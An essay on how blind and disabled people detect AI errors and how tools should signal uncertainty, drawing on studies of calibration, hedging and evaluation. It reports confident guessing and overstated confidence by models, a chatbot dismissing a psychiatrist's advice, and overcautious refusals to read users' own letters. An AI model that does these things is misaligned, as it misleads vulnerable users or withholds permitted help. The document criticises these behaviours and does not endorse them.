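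Blind users sometimes blame themselves for an AI tool's errors, which Sakib, Zhang and colleagues call "self-blame bias" in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026). They interviewed only six people, but other users describe the same thing. One of Alharbi and colleagues' interviewees wondered whether the inaccuracy was "really more my picture taking skills". Silverman, who has never seen a photograph, said on the podcast that she had never managed to take pictures AI could reliably interpret, and was sure that poor images had caused the hallucinations she encountered.

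She may be right about the cause, since models do much worse on flawed photographs. But people could identify the products in the flawed photographs that Garg and colleagues used, so the photographs contained enough information. Blur also explains why a model can't read a label, but it doesn't explain why the model names a product anyway.

Blaming the photograph has some practical value, since it leads people to take another one. The danger is that a user who believes only bad pictures cause errors will probably trust any answer based on a picture they think is good.

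### How people check, and what they miss

People usually check only when something seems wrong. In Hong and Kacorri's interviews, participants said they never checked the answers in 9 of 20 pairings of participant and app, often because they trusted the app or thought errors were easy to spot. The most common reason for checking was doubt about a particular answer. A plausible error raises no such doubt, so people may not check when they most need to, even if they have a very good way to do it.

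Users can most easily check an answer by comparing it with what they already know or can feel. One of Alharbi and colleagues' interviewees rejected "light blue" as the color of a shirt because the material felt like that of their lavender one. In *Say It My Way*, a participant asked for the expiry date on a bag of salad and heard "February 2024", which she knew was far too old. She probably would not have noticed an error of a week. Others in that study accepted wrong readings of microwave panels and washing machine knobs, which they had no easy way to check.

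People can sometimes check a tool's answer safely by acting on it. A teacher whom Alharbi and colleagues interviewed asked Be My AI for the extension number on his work phone, then called it and reached the school counsellor. Checking a medicine dose by taking it would not be safe.

Taking more photographs helps when the first one missed something. In *Say It My Way*, extra pictures resolved 66% of the cases in which the information was missing or unreadable. One of Sakib and colleagues' participants takes three or four pictures from different angles and believes the answer if it stays the same. If a tool is wrong 10% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of three wrong answers in a row is 1 in 1,000. But the errors often aren't independent. If a product's packaging resembles that of a better-known brand, the model may misidentify it from every angle. Taking several pictures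 of every tin is also slow.

Software can help people find some of these errors. Chen and colleagues showed 15 blind and low-vision people how several AI descriptions of the same image differed, and the participants identified 4.9 times as many unreliable claims as they did with a single description. Comparing descriptions can't reveal an error that appears in all of them.

Checking with a second app can reveal an error without revealing the correct answer. One person photographed a room, got "clock" from one app and "hat" from another, and still could not tell which, if either, was right. Agreement between apps can also mislead, because several popular apps have used the same family of models. Even different models can make the same error, as three did with a pack of Sprite Zero in an example from Garg and colleagues.

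A barcode is a better second source, because the scanner looks up the product instead of guessing from its appearance. One of Sakib and colleagues' participants scans the barcode first and then checks whether the AI's answer matches. But Alharbi and colleagues interviewed another blind shopper who spent about six minutes finding the barcode on a product from a Mexican grocery, and the app then didn't recognise it. Product barcodes also don't usually give the expiry date or the dose a doctor prescribed.

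People also question the AI tool itself, which sometimes helps. When asked to prove that the dog in the sample photograph was a guide dog, Be My AI said it had assumed so because of the white cane. But it kept calling another user's white cane a "hiking pole" after she questioned it. One of Sakib and colleagues' participants asked "Are you sure that's a red shirt?" and was told that it was maroon. The user can't tell whether the new answer came from rechecking the image or was only a response to the challenge.

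A sighted person is usually the best check, and people ask one when they can. One blind man asks the drivers who pick him up what colour his shirt is. A teacher waited for colleagues to finish talking before asking whether the staff room really had a vending machine, as Be My AI had correctly said. Each of these checks takes only a short wait and a small favour, but frequent requests can become tiresome, and a participant in MacLeod and colleagues' study described her daughter's weary "mooooommmmm". Someone who lives alone may have to call a volunteer or wait, and private papers are a further difficulty because another person has to see them.

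### Checking advice while in distress

A person who asks a chatbot for emotional support can check some of its answers. In *Understanding Attitudes and Trust of Generative AI Chatbots for Social Anxiety Support* (2025), several participants looked up references from a chatbot and found that they were made up. But most advice can't be checked this way. Whether to confront a parent or leave a job depends on the person's circumstances, and the chatbot has only the information they have typed about them.

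People therefore fall back on their own judgement. In *Generative Confidants* (2026), a diary and interview study of people who used AI for emotional support, the most common worry, raised by 13 participants, was misleading advice that showed no understanding of their situation. They had to decide for themselves which answers to rely on. In *An Answer-Shaped Object*, an essay on AppleVis, a forum for blind users of Apple products, a blind writer explains that she could check an AI description of a view over Paris against what she knew of the city, but might not be able to judge advice about a depressed husband, because she isn't a therapist and the answer could be "subtly wrong" in ways she couldn't detect.

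Distress may make this harder, because the illness can affect the judgement the person relies on. To someone who already feels worthless, a reply that agrees may seem more accurate than one that doesn't. This worry is reasonable but not established, since the studies above record what people said about trust, not how much bad advice they recognised.

Another person can also help users tell when a tool is wrong, but a chatbot can undermine that check by dismissing the person's advice, as Hengesbach and Winters' therapist character did with a psychiatrist's opinion. An image describer that misreads a medicine label doesn't also urge the user to ignore the pharmacist.

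### People with intellectual disabilities

No published study seems to have measured how well people with intellectual disabilities detect errors in AI output. Hanuschock and Silverman's analysis gives no separate figures for them, and the results of experiments on blind users can't be applied to them because the difficulty is different. Checking an answer can mean remembering that the tool makes mistakes, finding another source and comparing it with the answer. Any of these steps may be hard for someone with an intellectual disability, though people vary widely and many have experience of asking for help.

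If someone uses a chatbot to put a letter about their benefits into plain language and it leaves out a deadline, they would have to find the deadline in the original letter, which they couldn't follow. A relative or support worker could compare the two versions, but then the person has to share the letter and loses some of the independence the tool offered. Researchers could measure how often people notice such omissions, much as Hong and Kacorri did with groceries. Until someone does, a company that tells these users to "check important information" has no evidence that they can.

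## How should a model tell users what it does not know?

A model should tell users which part of an answer is doubtful and what to do about it. A general warning such as "AI can make mistakes" does neither. Experiments so far suggest that specific warnings work better than general ones, although most are small and few used blind people's own photographs. A model can only give specific warnings if it can distinguish its weak answers from its sound ones.

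### What a model can know about its own answers

One clue is the probability that a model gives each candidate token before it picks one. For a sharp photograph of a tin, "pears" might get 0.99. For a blurred one, "pears" might get 0.55 and "peaches" 0.40, but the user hears "pears" in both cases. A developer can turn these numbers into a confidence score by averaging them over the T tokens of the answer:

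confidence = (1/T) × Σ P(token | picture, question, earlier tokens)

The score is rough because a probability can also be low when the model is only choosing between two words for the same thing, such as "tin" and "can". Many companies don't give app makers access to these probabilities.

A developer can instead prompt the model to give a confidence score. Developers can do this with almost any model, but the score is generated text like the rest of the answer, so it may reflect how confident people usually sound more than how clear the picture is.

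Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested both scores on Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model. It had to choose among four names for each of 100 dishes, first in clean photographs and then in versions that Ferdous had darkened, blurred or otherwise damaged. The last two columns of the table give the chance that a right answer had a higher score than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss:

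| Photographs | Answers right | Stated confidence | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong glare | 87% | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Strong motion blur | 93% | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Moderately dark | 92% | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Very dark | 22% | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Token probabilities worked well in the first three rows, though each row contains only 7 to 13 wrong answers. The model's stated confidence averaged between 87% and 90% in every condition. In very dark photographs, the model did no better than guessing, yet its stated confidence was still 87% and its token probabilities hardly fell. Ferdous therefore recommends that an app check the quality of the picture before the model answers.

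Another method is to ask the same question several times and compare the answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All were wrong, and a developer could have told from the spread alone that the model was guessing. Agreement is less informative, because similar answers can all be wrong. When the researchers asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", the model answered 2 or 3 in all ten attempts, although the right answer is 1.

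### Why models guess

Models first learn by imitating an enormous amount of text. They learn Einstein's birthday well because it appears often, but no pattern in the text would let them work out an obscure person's birthday. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has completed only this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The dose on one person's prescription probably doesn't appear in the training text at all, so if the photograph doesn't show it, the model can only guess from which doses are common.

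The model could still answer that it doesn't know, but the usual way of scoring models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives the example of guessing a birthday, which has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point, while declining has none. Over thousands of questions, a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical one that admits doubt. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

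Training can then push models in the same direction, especially if human raters prefer confident answers. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which the paper reprints, are consistent with this. The model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards preferred answers, and less so afterwards.

The researchers propose that each test question state how confident the model should be before it answers. If the threshold is t, a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can then expect:

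expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is above zero only when p, the model's chance of being right, is greater than the threshold t. With a threshold of 90%, a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses nine. At 80% confidence, the model's expected score is −1 (0.8 − 0.2 × 9), so it should decline to answer. At 95%, the expected score is 0.5, so it should answer.

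Ideally the penalty for a wrong answer would match the harm it does, but Kalai and colleagues consider that impractical for general tests because the harm varies with the task and the user. The maker of a label reader could do this more easily, by setting a very high threshold for doses and a low one for shirt colours. Only an experiment with blind people can show whether models trained this way would mislead them less often.

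### How well calibrated are 2026 models?

The best models of early 2026 could judge their own answers about as well as a person, and the worst were very poor at it. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had 15 models answer 200 multiple-choice questions and rate their confidence in each answer. For some questions, only someone who had been there could know the answer, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

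The Brier score squares the difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and averages the results. A wrong answer scores 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.06 at 25%, so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared the best score, 0.103. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105.

Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for picking answers at random and always stating 25% confidence. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, although it was newer than several models that beat it. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same family, so an app maker who switches to a smaller model to save money may lose calibration as well as accuracy.

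Later models can still show large gaps between stated confidence and accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence on average and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the clean version of the questions and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

The gap was much wider on a harder task. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open mathematical conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. After the researchers removed unclear and already solved problems, 87 were left. The model's stated chances averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved nine. Solving nine open conjectures is impressive, but anyone who planned around the stated probabilities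 would have been badly misled.

The model's estimates were more useful for ranking problems than for predicting how often it would solve them. It solved 4 of the 17 problems that it rated at 75% or above (24%) and 5 of the other 70 (7%). A label-reading tool could likewise use its confidence to decide which answers to read out and which to hold back until it has another picture. The maker would first have to test the tool on blind users' photographs to find a sensible cut-off.

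For photographs, a single confidence score also combines uncertainty about what the letters are with uncertainty about what they mean. A new photograph helps only with the first. *VL-Calibration* (2026) describes a training method that makes a model give separate scores for its reading of the image and its reasoning. It points out that a model's expectations about language can otherwise hide its uncertainty about the image.

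Separate scores don't guarantee that either one is based on the answer it accompanies. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested a model trained by this method, changing the visual description and reasoning the model wrote before giving its scores. The visual score barely changed in roughly 70% to 79% of cases, compared with 64% to 73% for the model without this training. A model can therefore be better calibrated on average even when its score depends little on what it has just described.

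### Disclaimers, percentages and quality scores

A standing disclaimer is the same for every answer, so, like Qwen's constant 87% to 90%, it can't help anyone tell a right answer from a wrong one. It may also tell people what they already know. In *Everyday Uncertainty*, Tang, Abdolrahmani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 blind users of generative AI and found that they treated all information as tentative, including what sighted helpers told them. Interviews can't show how many errors these users catch, but they suggest that another general reminder would add little.

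A disclaimer is more useful when it names a task. Be My Eyes advises people not to use its AI for medicines, so they know when to use another method. Such advice has limits, since many of the people Garg and colleagues surveyed relied on AI alone for medicine labels anyway.

Confidence percentages are specific to each answer, but their accuracy depends on the model's calibration. If an app showed users a confidence of 98% from a model that is right 82% of the time, they would expect one error in 50 answers and get nearly one in five.

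*Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) tries to replace the model's own number with a separate check of its explanation. In one example, a model answered that a photograph showed noon, citing a clock on a building and the shadows. Another model turned that explanation into yes-or-no questions about the picture and confirmed half of them, for a "visual fidelity" score of 0.50. A second score, "contrastiveness", measured how strongly the explanation supported "noon" over other times of day. It was 0.57, partly because the explanation left out the time shown on the clock.

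The researchers then asked people to judge a model's answers without seeing the pictures. Showing them the product of the two scores raised their accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and cut the rate at which they believed wrong answers by 15.4 points. Describing the quality of the explanation in words helped more than showing a number.

The method was much weaker on the VizWiz photographs, which blind people took themselves. With GPT-4o, the combined score was slightly higher on average for wrong answers than for right ones, though the difference could be due to chance. A score like that would be useless or misleading in an app for blind people. The method worked better with one of the two open models tested, so makers would have to check it on every model they use.

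### Hedged wording

The wording of a hedge can change how people explain an error, even when it adds no information. In the online experiment by MacLeod and colleagues, some captions stressed the chance of being right and others the chance of being wrong. One of the latter, quoted by Chen and colleagues, was "there's a 20% chance I could be wrong", which means the same as "80% sure". When a caption didn't match its tweet, participants who read wording that stressed error were more inclined to think the caption was wrong, and less inclined to imagine missing details that would reconcile the two.

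Those captions were a sentence long, so one hedge could cover the whole caption. A current model may make a dozen claims in one description, and a hedge at the start doesn't show which claim is doubtful.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compares hedging with being precise. A worker placed pieces, getting only about 36% of them right, and graders decided from the worker's messages whether to accept each move:

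| Worker's message | Apparent confidence (0–100) | Wrong moves accepted | Right moves accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 85.5 | 78% | 79% |
| Precise description of the move | 85.7 | 57% | 79% |
| Worker's own hedges | 56.6 | 50% | 60% |

The hedges made the worker seem much less confident, but the graders then rejected many more right moves and still accepted half of the wrong ones. Precise descriptions stopped nearly as many wrong moves with almost no loss of right ones, probably because they gave the graders something to check. Placing pieces is very different from reading labels, so this result is only suggestive. But it fits how blind people catch errors in practice, mostly by comparing details with what they already know.

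Misplaced hedges can also mislead users. One participant in the study by Chen and colleagues thought a description was very reliable because it didn't contain words like "perhaps", but it was among those with the most factual errors. Another became suspicious because a model wrote that something "appears to be" a baseball card and later named the team without hedging. People use hedges to judge reliability, so if a model hedges about what it can see clearly but not about its guesses, they may doubt accurate details and believe errors.

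### Marking details on which models disagree

Chen and colleagues built a system that finds doubtful details by comparing several descriptions of the same picture. It sends the picture and the same question to three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet), three times each. Another model splits the nine descriptions into small factual claims and groups those about the same thing. It then writes one combined description that keeps the alternatives, such as a table with a "marble or glass or wood top". It also writes a short summary of where the models' descriptions agree, where they conflict and which details come from only some of the models.

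Fifteen blind and low-vision people tried it on nine difficult pictures. Each person got a single description for three pictures, a plain list of all nine descriptions for another three, and the combined description and summary for the last three. They had up to four minutes per picture to point out anything that seemed incorrect, speculative or a matter of opinion.

| Measure | Single description | List of nine | Combined version |
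|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per picture | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Incorrect or speculative claims flagged | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| Sound claims wrongly flagged | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability (1–7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

The researchers' headline figure, that people identified 4.9 times as many unreliable claims, comes from the first row (2.62 ÷ 0.53), which counts every flag, including opinions and mistaken flags. The next two rows are more informative because they show that people became more accurate as well as more suspicious. Of the flags that the researchers could mark as right or wrong, 78% were right with a single description and 88% with the combined version.

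Part of the increase is probably just because nine descriptions contain more errors than one. The study counted the errors people found but didn't measure what share of all the errors these were, so it can't show how many a user would still miss.

It also can't show whether people lost trust in correct claims. Participants rated the reliability of each description as a whole, so the fall from 5.78 to 3.93 might reflect sensible doubt about the wrong parts or a vaguer distrust of everything. There are signs of both. One participant flagged a correct figure for Romania on a map because it appeared in only some of the models' descriptions. Another said the list of agreements made her feel "pretty secure", which suggests she still trusted those claims.

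Agreement between models gives users false security when the models share an error, as three did with the pack of Sprite Zero. An app could reduce this danger by labeling claims that models agree on as "agreed", never "confirmed", and by using a barcode where there is one.

Eleven of the 15 participants liked the short summary best, and 13 found the plain list too much to process. Running three models nine times is slower and more expensive than running one once, so it makes more sense for describing a medicine label than a shirt. The participants seemed to agree, since 14 of the 18 pictures they chose to try themselves involved high stakes, such as health or the path of a tornado.

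### Asking for a better photograph

When a picture is poor, the most useful reply often explains how to take a better one. In *Say It My Way*, blind people who used Be My AI got little or no guidance with the camera, and the app described positions relative to the edges of the picture, which they couldn't see. An instruction such as "Centre the label in the frame" also relies on edges the user can't see.

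Participants in the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues wanted instructions they could follow by touch. For example, an app could warn someone that a receipt is upside down, then tell them to keep the phone where it is and turn the receipt. Naming the fault, as in "The label is in shadow," gives people something to fix and also helps reduce self-blame. Sakib and colleagues found that people took a failure personally when the tool gave them no specific feedback.

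But an app shouldn't ask the user to fix every problem. Garg and colleagues criticise earlier research for concentrating on getting blind people to take better pictures, when that isn't always possible. Software can automatically turn an upside-down picture the right way up and enlarge parts of a photograph before the model processes them. If two attempts with clear instructions have failed, the user is unlikely to welcome a third request, and the app should offer another way to get the information.

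### Declining to answer and handing over to a person

An app should abstain when the picture doesn't contain the answer, but it can easily abstain for the wrong reasons. The app that Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues built often declined to read text that it treated as sensitive, yet it didn't abstain when text was unreadable. How often an app declines is therefore a poor measure of whether it declines at the right times.

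Among the newer models Vohra and Xu tested, Gemini models gave confident wrong answers far more often than Claude models did when a detail was lost. The difference is between developers, not a limit of the technology, so a maker can improve an app's abstention by choosing a different model.

A model can also answer part of a question. If it can read a product's name but not its expiry date, it can give the name and say that it can't read the date. Some users want more than this, such as the diary study participant who asked for "best-effort estimates with caveats" where the app had been leaving things out.

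If the model still cannot answer after a new photograph, the last step is to connect the user to a person, as Be My Eyes lets users do from inside the AI chat. This would probably work better if the app, with the user's permission, passed on what it had already read. A volunteer who knows that only the expiry date is missing can immediately ask to see the side of the packet with the date, and may not need to see anything else.

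### A blurred medicine label

Suppose a blind person photographs a box of tablets and asks what they are and how to take them. The phone moved, so only the first four letters of the name, "METO", are legible, and none of the smaller print is. A poor reply would be, "This is a box of metoprolol 50 mg tablets. Take one tablet twice a day." The model has read four letters and filled in the rest from what such boxes usually contain. The guess may be right, but metoclopramide starts with the same four letters, and it treats nausea, while metoprolol treats high blood pressure and heart conditions.

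A standard hedge hardly improves this: "This appears to be metoprolol, possibly 50 mg. It may say to take one tablet twice a day. AI can make mistakes, so please check with a professional." It expresses the same mild doubt about the name, strength and directions, although the model had some evidence for the name and none for the dose. A refusal such as "I can't help with medication" avoids a wrong dose, but the user doesn't learn that the picture was blurred or that a steadier one might work.

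A better reply would be: "The picture is too blurred for me to read the strength or the directions, so it isn't safe to use for working out a dose. The name starts with M-E-T-O. It may be metoprolol, but that's a guess, because other medicines start the same way. For a clearer picture, you could lay the box on a table and hold the phone still above it, or you could ask a pharmacist."

This reply gives the letters the model read, labels the name as a guess and doesn't guess the dose. A guess at the name, with a caveat, can help someone who owns two boxes and knows what they are. A guess at the dose has little use except for deciding how much to take, and people may remember the number and forget the caveat. The reply also begins with the most dangerous thing the model doesn't know, so someone who stops listening after one sentence has still heard the most important part.

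If the second photograph is sharp, the model should read the directions word for word, because a paraphrase makes a guess harder to notice. The app could also read the strength with several models and ask for another picture if they disagree. Even then, the user should compare the dose with what the doctor or pharmacist told them. One participant in the study by Sakib and colleagues said, "If it's medicine, I am not going to trust the AI 100%."

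No published experiment seems to have compared replies like these. The design is inferred from narrower results, such as how the graders responded to precise descriptions and what blind users have asked for.

### Do warnings make speech output too long?

The better reply has 60 words, compared with 15 in the poor one. Someone reading on a screen can skim past a caveat, but someone listening has to wait for it to finish. Replies are already long. In *Say It My Way*, they were typically more than ten times as long as what participants typed or dictated, and the app had no setting to shorten them.

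An app could cut descriptions of a room's mood to make space for warnings, such as when it can't read a dose. One participant in the diary study objected to phrases like "warm setting" as "manipulative". The app could also keep warnings short by default ("Dose unreadable. Retake?") and give the reasons only when the user asks.

Many blind people speed up their screen reader's voice, so they could easily miss a brief hedge. Akter, Swaminathan and Kapadia, in *Toward Effective Communication of AI-Based Decisions in Assistive Tools*, study how to convey confidence or doubt at these speeds. For example, a voice could slow down for the uncertain words, which would add a fraction of a second but no words.

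### Do people stop listening to warnings?

People have good reason to ignore warnings that are nearly always false alarms. Suppose a tool gets 5 answers in 100 wrong. If it warns about all 100, only 5% of the warnings are justified. If it warns about ten answers and catches four of the five errors, 40% are justified, and the user hears a tenth as many. The better a tool's confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones, the more selective it can be, which would make its warnings more accurate and less tiresome.

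Selective warnings also carry a risk. The fifth error now comes without a warning, and a user who has learned that the tool flags uncertain answers may trust an unflagged one more than before. Leaving an answer unflagged becomes an implicit claim that it is reliable. For questions about shirts and soup, the benefit of selective warnings probably outweighs this risk. For doses, a maker could reasonably have the tool recommend a second check every time, because even one missed error in 100 answers may be too many.

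### Can vague language confuse people?

Phrases such as "possibly", "it appears" and "moderately supported" leave the listener to work out how much doubt the speaker means. Working this out could be hard for some autistic people, who may take words literally, and for some people with intellectual disabilities. There seems to be very little direct evidence about how either group understands a model's hedges.

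The closest evidence comes from a study by Chen and colleagues, who offered 15 blind participants several ways of showing how many descriptions supported a claim. Only two preferred verbal labels such as "poorly supported", and several others called these "ambiguous" or "confusing". Five preferred to hear which models had made the claim, four liked percentages and four wanted no indicator. No single format will suit everyone, so users should be able to choose.

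Vague wording is a bigger problem than doubt itself. "I can't read the number. Ask Sam to read it" is plain and literal, and it leaves the listener less to work out than "this may be 50 mg, but please verify important information". A tool could use the same short sentence every time it can't read something, so that people learn what it means. Makers should test such sentences with autistic people and people with intellectual disabilities before relying on them, since wording that seems plain to a designer may not be plain to these users.

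### Do refusals deny disabled people what others can see?

The app in the diary study refused to read one participant's letter but transcribed another's in full, including details of his salary payments. A third participant got past a refusal by accident when he misspelled his request. Sighted people can read their own post without anyone's permission. A blind person whose app refuses may have to show the letter to a neighbour, so a refusal meant to protect privacy can reduce it.

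Descriptions of people raise the same problem. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o refused to describe people in images, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet described one person as having "well-defined eyebrows". Developers have a reason to be careful, because a tool that can name strangers from their faces would threaten everyone's privacy. That is a good argument against identifying people, but a much weaker one against mentioning someone's hair colour or clothes, which anyone in the room can see.

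In the medicine example, the model should decline to give the dose because the picture doesn't show it, not because the subject is sensitive. Once a picture does show the dose, the model should read it aloud. If a developer blocks something for other reasons, the app should make that clear to the user. Someone who hears only "I can't help with that" may keep photographing a letter that was legible in the first picture.

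## How can a tool's reliability be tested for the people who will depend on it?

A good test runs the tool on the inputs its users really produce, counts the errors that would hurt them, and gives separate results for each group. It also measures how often people believe the wrong answers. A maker, a regulator or a disability organisation could follow these steps:

1. State the claim as a user, a task, a set of conditions and an error rate.
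2. Collect real inputs from those users, including bad ones.
3. Have disabled people define which errors matter.
4. Score errors by severity.
5. Report the results for each subgroup, with enough trials to support the claim.
6. Test people and the tool together, including any warnings.
7. Monitor the tool after release.
8. Test it again whenever the underlying model changes.

No published benchmark seems to cover all eight, but several from 2025 and 2026 do some of them well.

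### Stating the claim

Nobody can test a claim that a tool is "98% accurate" without knowing who is using it and for what. A testable claim would be that when blind adults photograph medicine packets at home, the app reads out a wrong dose in fewer than 1% of its answers. A tester who found wrong doses in 3% of a large sample of these answers would disprove it.

The claim also has to specify what the percentage is a percentage of. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, studied Ash, a mental health chatbot whose maker employs most of them. An AI model screened 20,000 real conversations for signs of suicide risk or self-injury and flagged 800. Clinicians read the flagged conversations that Ash's own safety software had missed. They confirmed a risk in 80, and in three of those Ash had given the user no crisis resources.

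Those three failures are 0.015% of all the conversations, 0.38% of the flagged ones, and 3.75% of the 80 confirmed cases. All three figures are correct, but the last is closest to what someone at risk of self-harm needs to know. It is still too high, because it leaves out the cases that the safety software caught.

### Collecting real inputs

Testers often remove the inputs that matter most. Garg and colleagues avoided this by using photographs that blind people had taken for their own purposes. By contrast, Kim, An and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?*, built a test of walking directions from 1,152 street scenes, choosing only pictures that sighted annotators could make out and that contained at least five detectable objects. This made scoring practical, but the test doesn't measure how the models perform when the camera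 points at the pavement.

Videos posted online have a similar weakness, because people who run a channel have probably had more practice at filming than most. Liu and colleagues took 530 of VIABench's 761 videos from visually impaired people's channels on sites such as YouTube. Trained annotators staged and filmed the other 231 after labelling the real ones, because public footage rarely showed someone following a model's instructions step by step.

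The test tasks should also be realistic. In the diary study *Say It My Way*, about 40% of interactions included a request for a description, 20% a request to read text, and 10% a question about where something was. A tester could use those shares to estimate everyday accuracy. Tasks where a mistake is dangerous, such as reading a dose, may be too rare to assess in a sample of everyday tasks, so the tester should collect extra examples and report them separately.

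Test results also depend on whether each trial is one photograph or a whole conversation. Roughly three in ten VizWiz questions can't be answered from the photograph. In *Say It My Way*, where people could send more pictures, only 5.5% of interactions included a question that was still unanswerable at the end. Testing whole conversations captures the benefit of asking for another photograph, which single-photograph tests miss, but it can hide how many attempts the user needed.

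### Which errors matter, and how much

Disabled people should help define what an error is before anyone counts them. When six blind and low-vision people rated early directions for Kim and colleagues, they asked for distances in metres or steps instead of general warnings to watch for cars. A sighted developer might well have considered those warnings a safety feature.

Disability groups can also contribute to a study's questions. A working group of 19 organisations helped shape the survey that Hanuschock and Silverman analysed. One respondent wanted companies to test captions "against the speech of people with different speech characteristics" and publish the results. They also wanted models with inequitable results to be disqualified until the vendors retrained them.

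An answer can be correct but useless. If someone asks for help finding a mug, "There is a mug on the table" may be true, but it doesn't help them reach it. *PAVE* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores correctness and usefulness separately when models answer questions about blind people's videos. Its training method marks each answer right or wrong, then rates its usefulness from 0 to 5, and a high usefulness rating can't outweigh an error. Three models trained this way gave slightly more accurate answers, and some of the answers were about half as long.

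The weakness is that AI models helped produce the reference answers. GPT-4o-mini scored the original answers, and a Gemini model rewrote those that scored below 85 out of 100. Four reviewers checked every result against the video, which is a serious safeguard, but a high score still partly reflects agreement with an AI model's ratings of what blind people find useful.

Once users have described the errors that affect them, the tester can sort them by severity:

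| Severity | Label reader | Captions |
|---|---|---|
| Minor: no real effect | Wrong colour for the box | "Those" for "these" |
| Costly: lost time or money | Wrong flavour of soup | Wrong room for a meeting |
| Serious: injury or loss of a right | Wrong dose, or a missing allergen | A dropped "not" in medical advice |

Test results should report the rate of serious errors separately, because an average can hide it. In *Evaluating the Quality of Psychotherapy Conversational Agents*, Sobowale and Humphrey (2025) describe a 34-item checklist called CAPE, which averages yes-or-no items within each section. Its section on monitoring and risk asks whether a chatbot tracks the user's progress, notices worsening symptoms and directs a suicidal user to human help. With three such items, a chatbot that fails any one of them scores 0.67, including the one about suicidal users. The four chatbots they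 tested in June 2024 scored between 0.67 and 0.75.

VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide, uses a better rule. Clinicians and researchers at Spring Health, a mental health company, developed it. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) explains that the test rates a conversation on five aspects of safety. The worst thing the chatbot does determines the rating for each, so a warm tone can't make up for failing to mention a crisis line.

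### How many trials each group needs

Suppose a label reader is 98% accurate on 95% of its inputs and 75% accurate on the other 5%. Its average accuracy is 96.85% (0.95 × 98 + 0.05 × 75), which hides a one-in-four failure rate on the harder inputs. Those inputs produce about 40% of the errors. If the harder inputs mostly come from people whose hands shake, the tool will fail those people close to a quarter of the time in daily use.

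Each group therefore needs enough trials to support the claim on its own. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound, the same 3/n limit that applied to Kuta's chatbot trial:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

To support a claim that a tool's error rate is "under 1%" for a group of users, its maker needs about 300 error-free trials in that group. If the maker spreads 300 trials evenly over six groups, each group gets 50, and even with no errors, the upper bound on each group's error rate is 6%.

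If one serious error occurs, the test needs about 475 trials instead of 300, and if two occur, it needs about 630. The tester has to fix the number of trials in advance, because otherwise a maker could keep testing until a lucky run brought the result under the claimed limit. Even a tool that meets the limit can fail the test. If its true error rate is 0.5%, half the claimed limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without an error. At 0.1%, the chance is 74%.

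The trials also have to be independent. Thirty photographs by one person share the same phone, kitchen and way of holding the camera, so they provide less information than 30 photographs by different people. A common correction is:

effective trials ≈ n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of trials per person, and r is the correlation between results from the same person. If ten people take 30 photographs each and r is 0.1, the 300 trials provide about as much information as 77 independent trials. The upper bound is then nearly 4% instead of 1%.

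A large sample may include few of the cases a test is meant to check. In Stamatis and colleagues' audit, clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found none in which Ash had failed to offer crisis resources to someone at risk. The paper correctly gives an upper bound of 0.5% for such failures among all conversations. But only six of the 600 involved any risk. Ash offered resources in all six, but the failure rate among people at risk could still be as high as 39% at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/6), since the 3/n approximation is inaccurate for so few trials).

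### Testing whether the model declines when it should

Ordinary accuracy tests contain few questions that a model should decline to answer, so a tester has to add some. The simplest method is to have a blind person photograph the same packet several times, from which the tester picks one clear picture and one too blurred to read. The clear picture shows the tester the right answer for both.

| Clear photograph | Blurred photograph | Likely meaning |
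|---|---|---|
| Right | Declines | The model responds properly to the picture |
| Right | Wrong | It guesses when it can't read |
| Right | Right | It guessed well, or the text was legible after all |
| Declines | Declines | It is too cautious |

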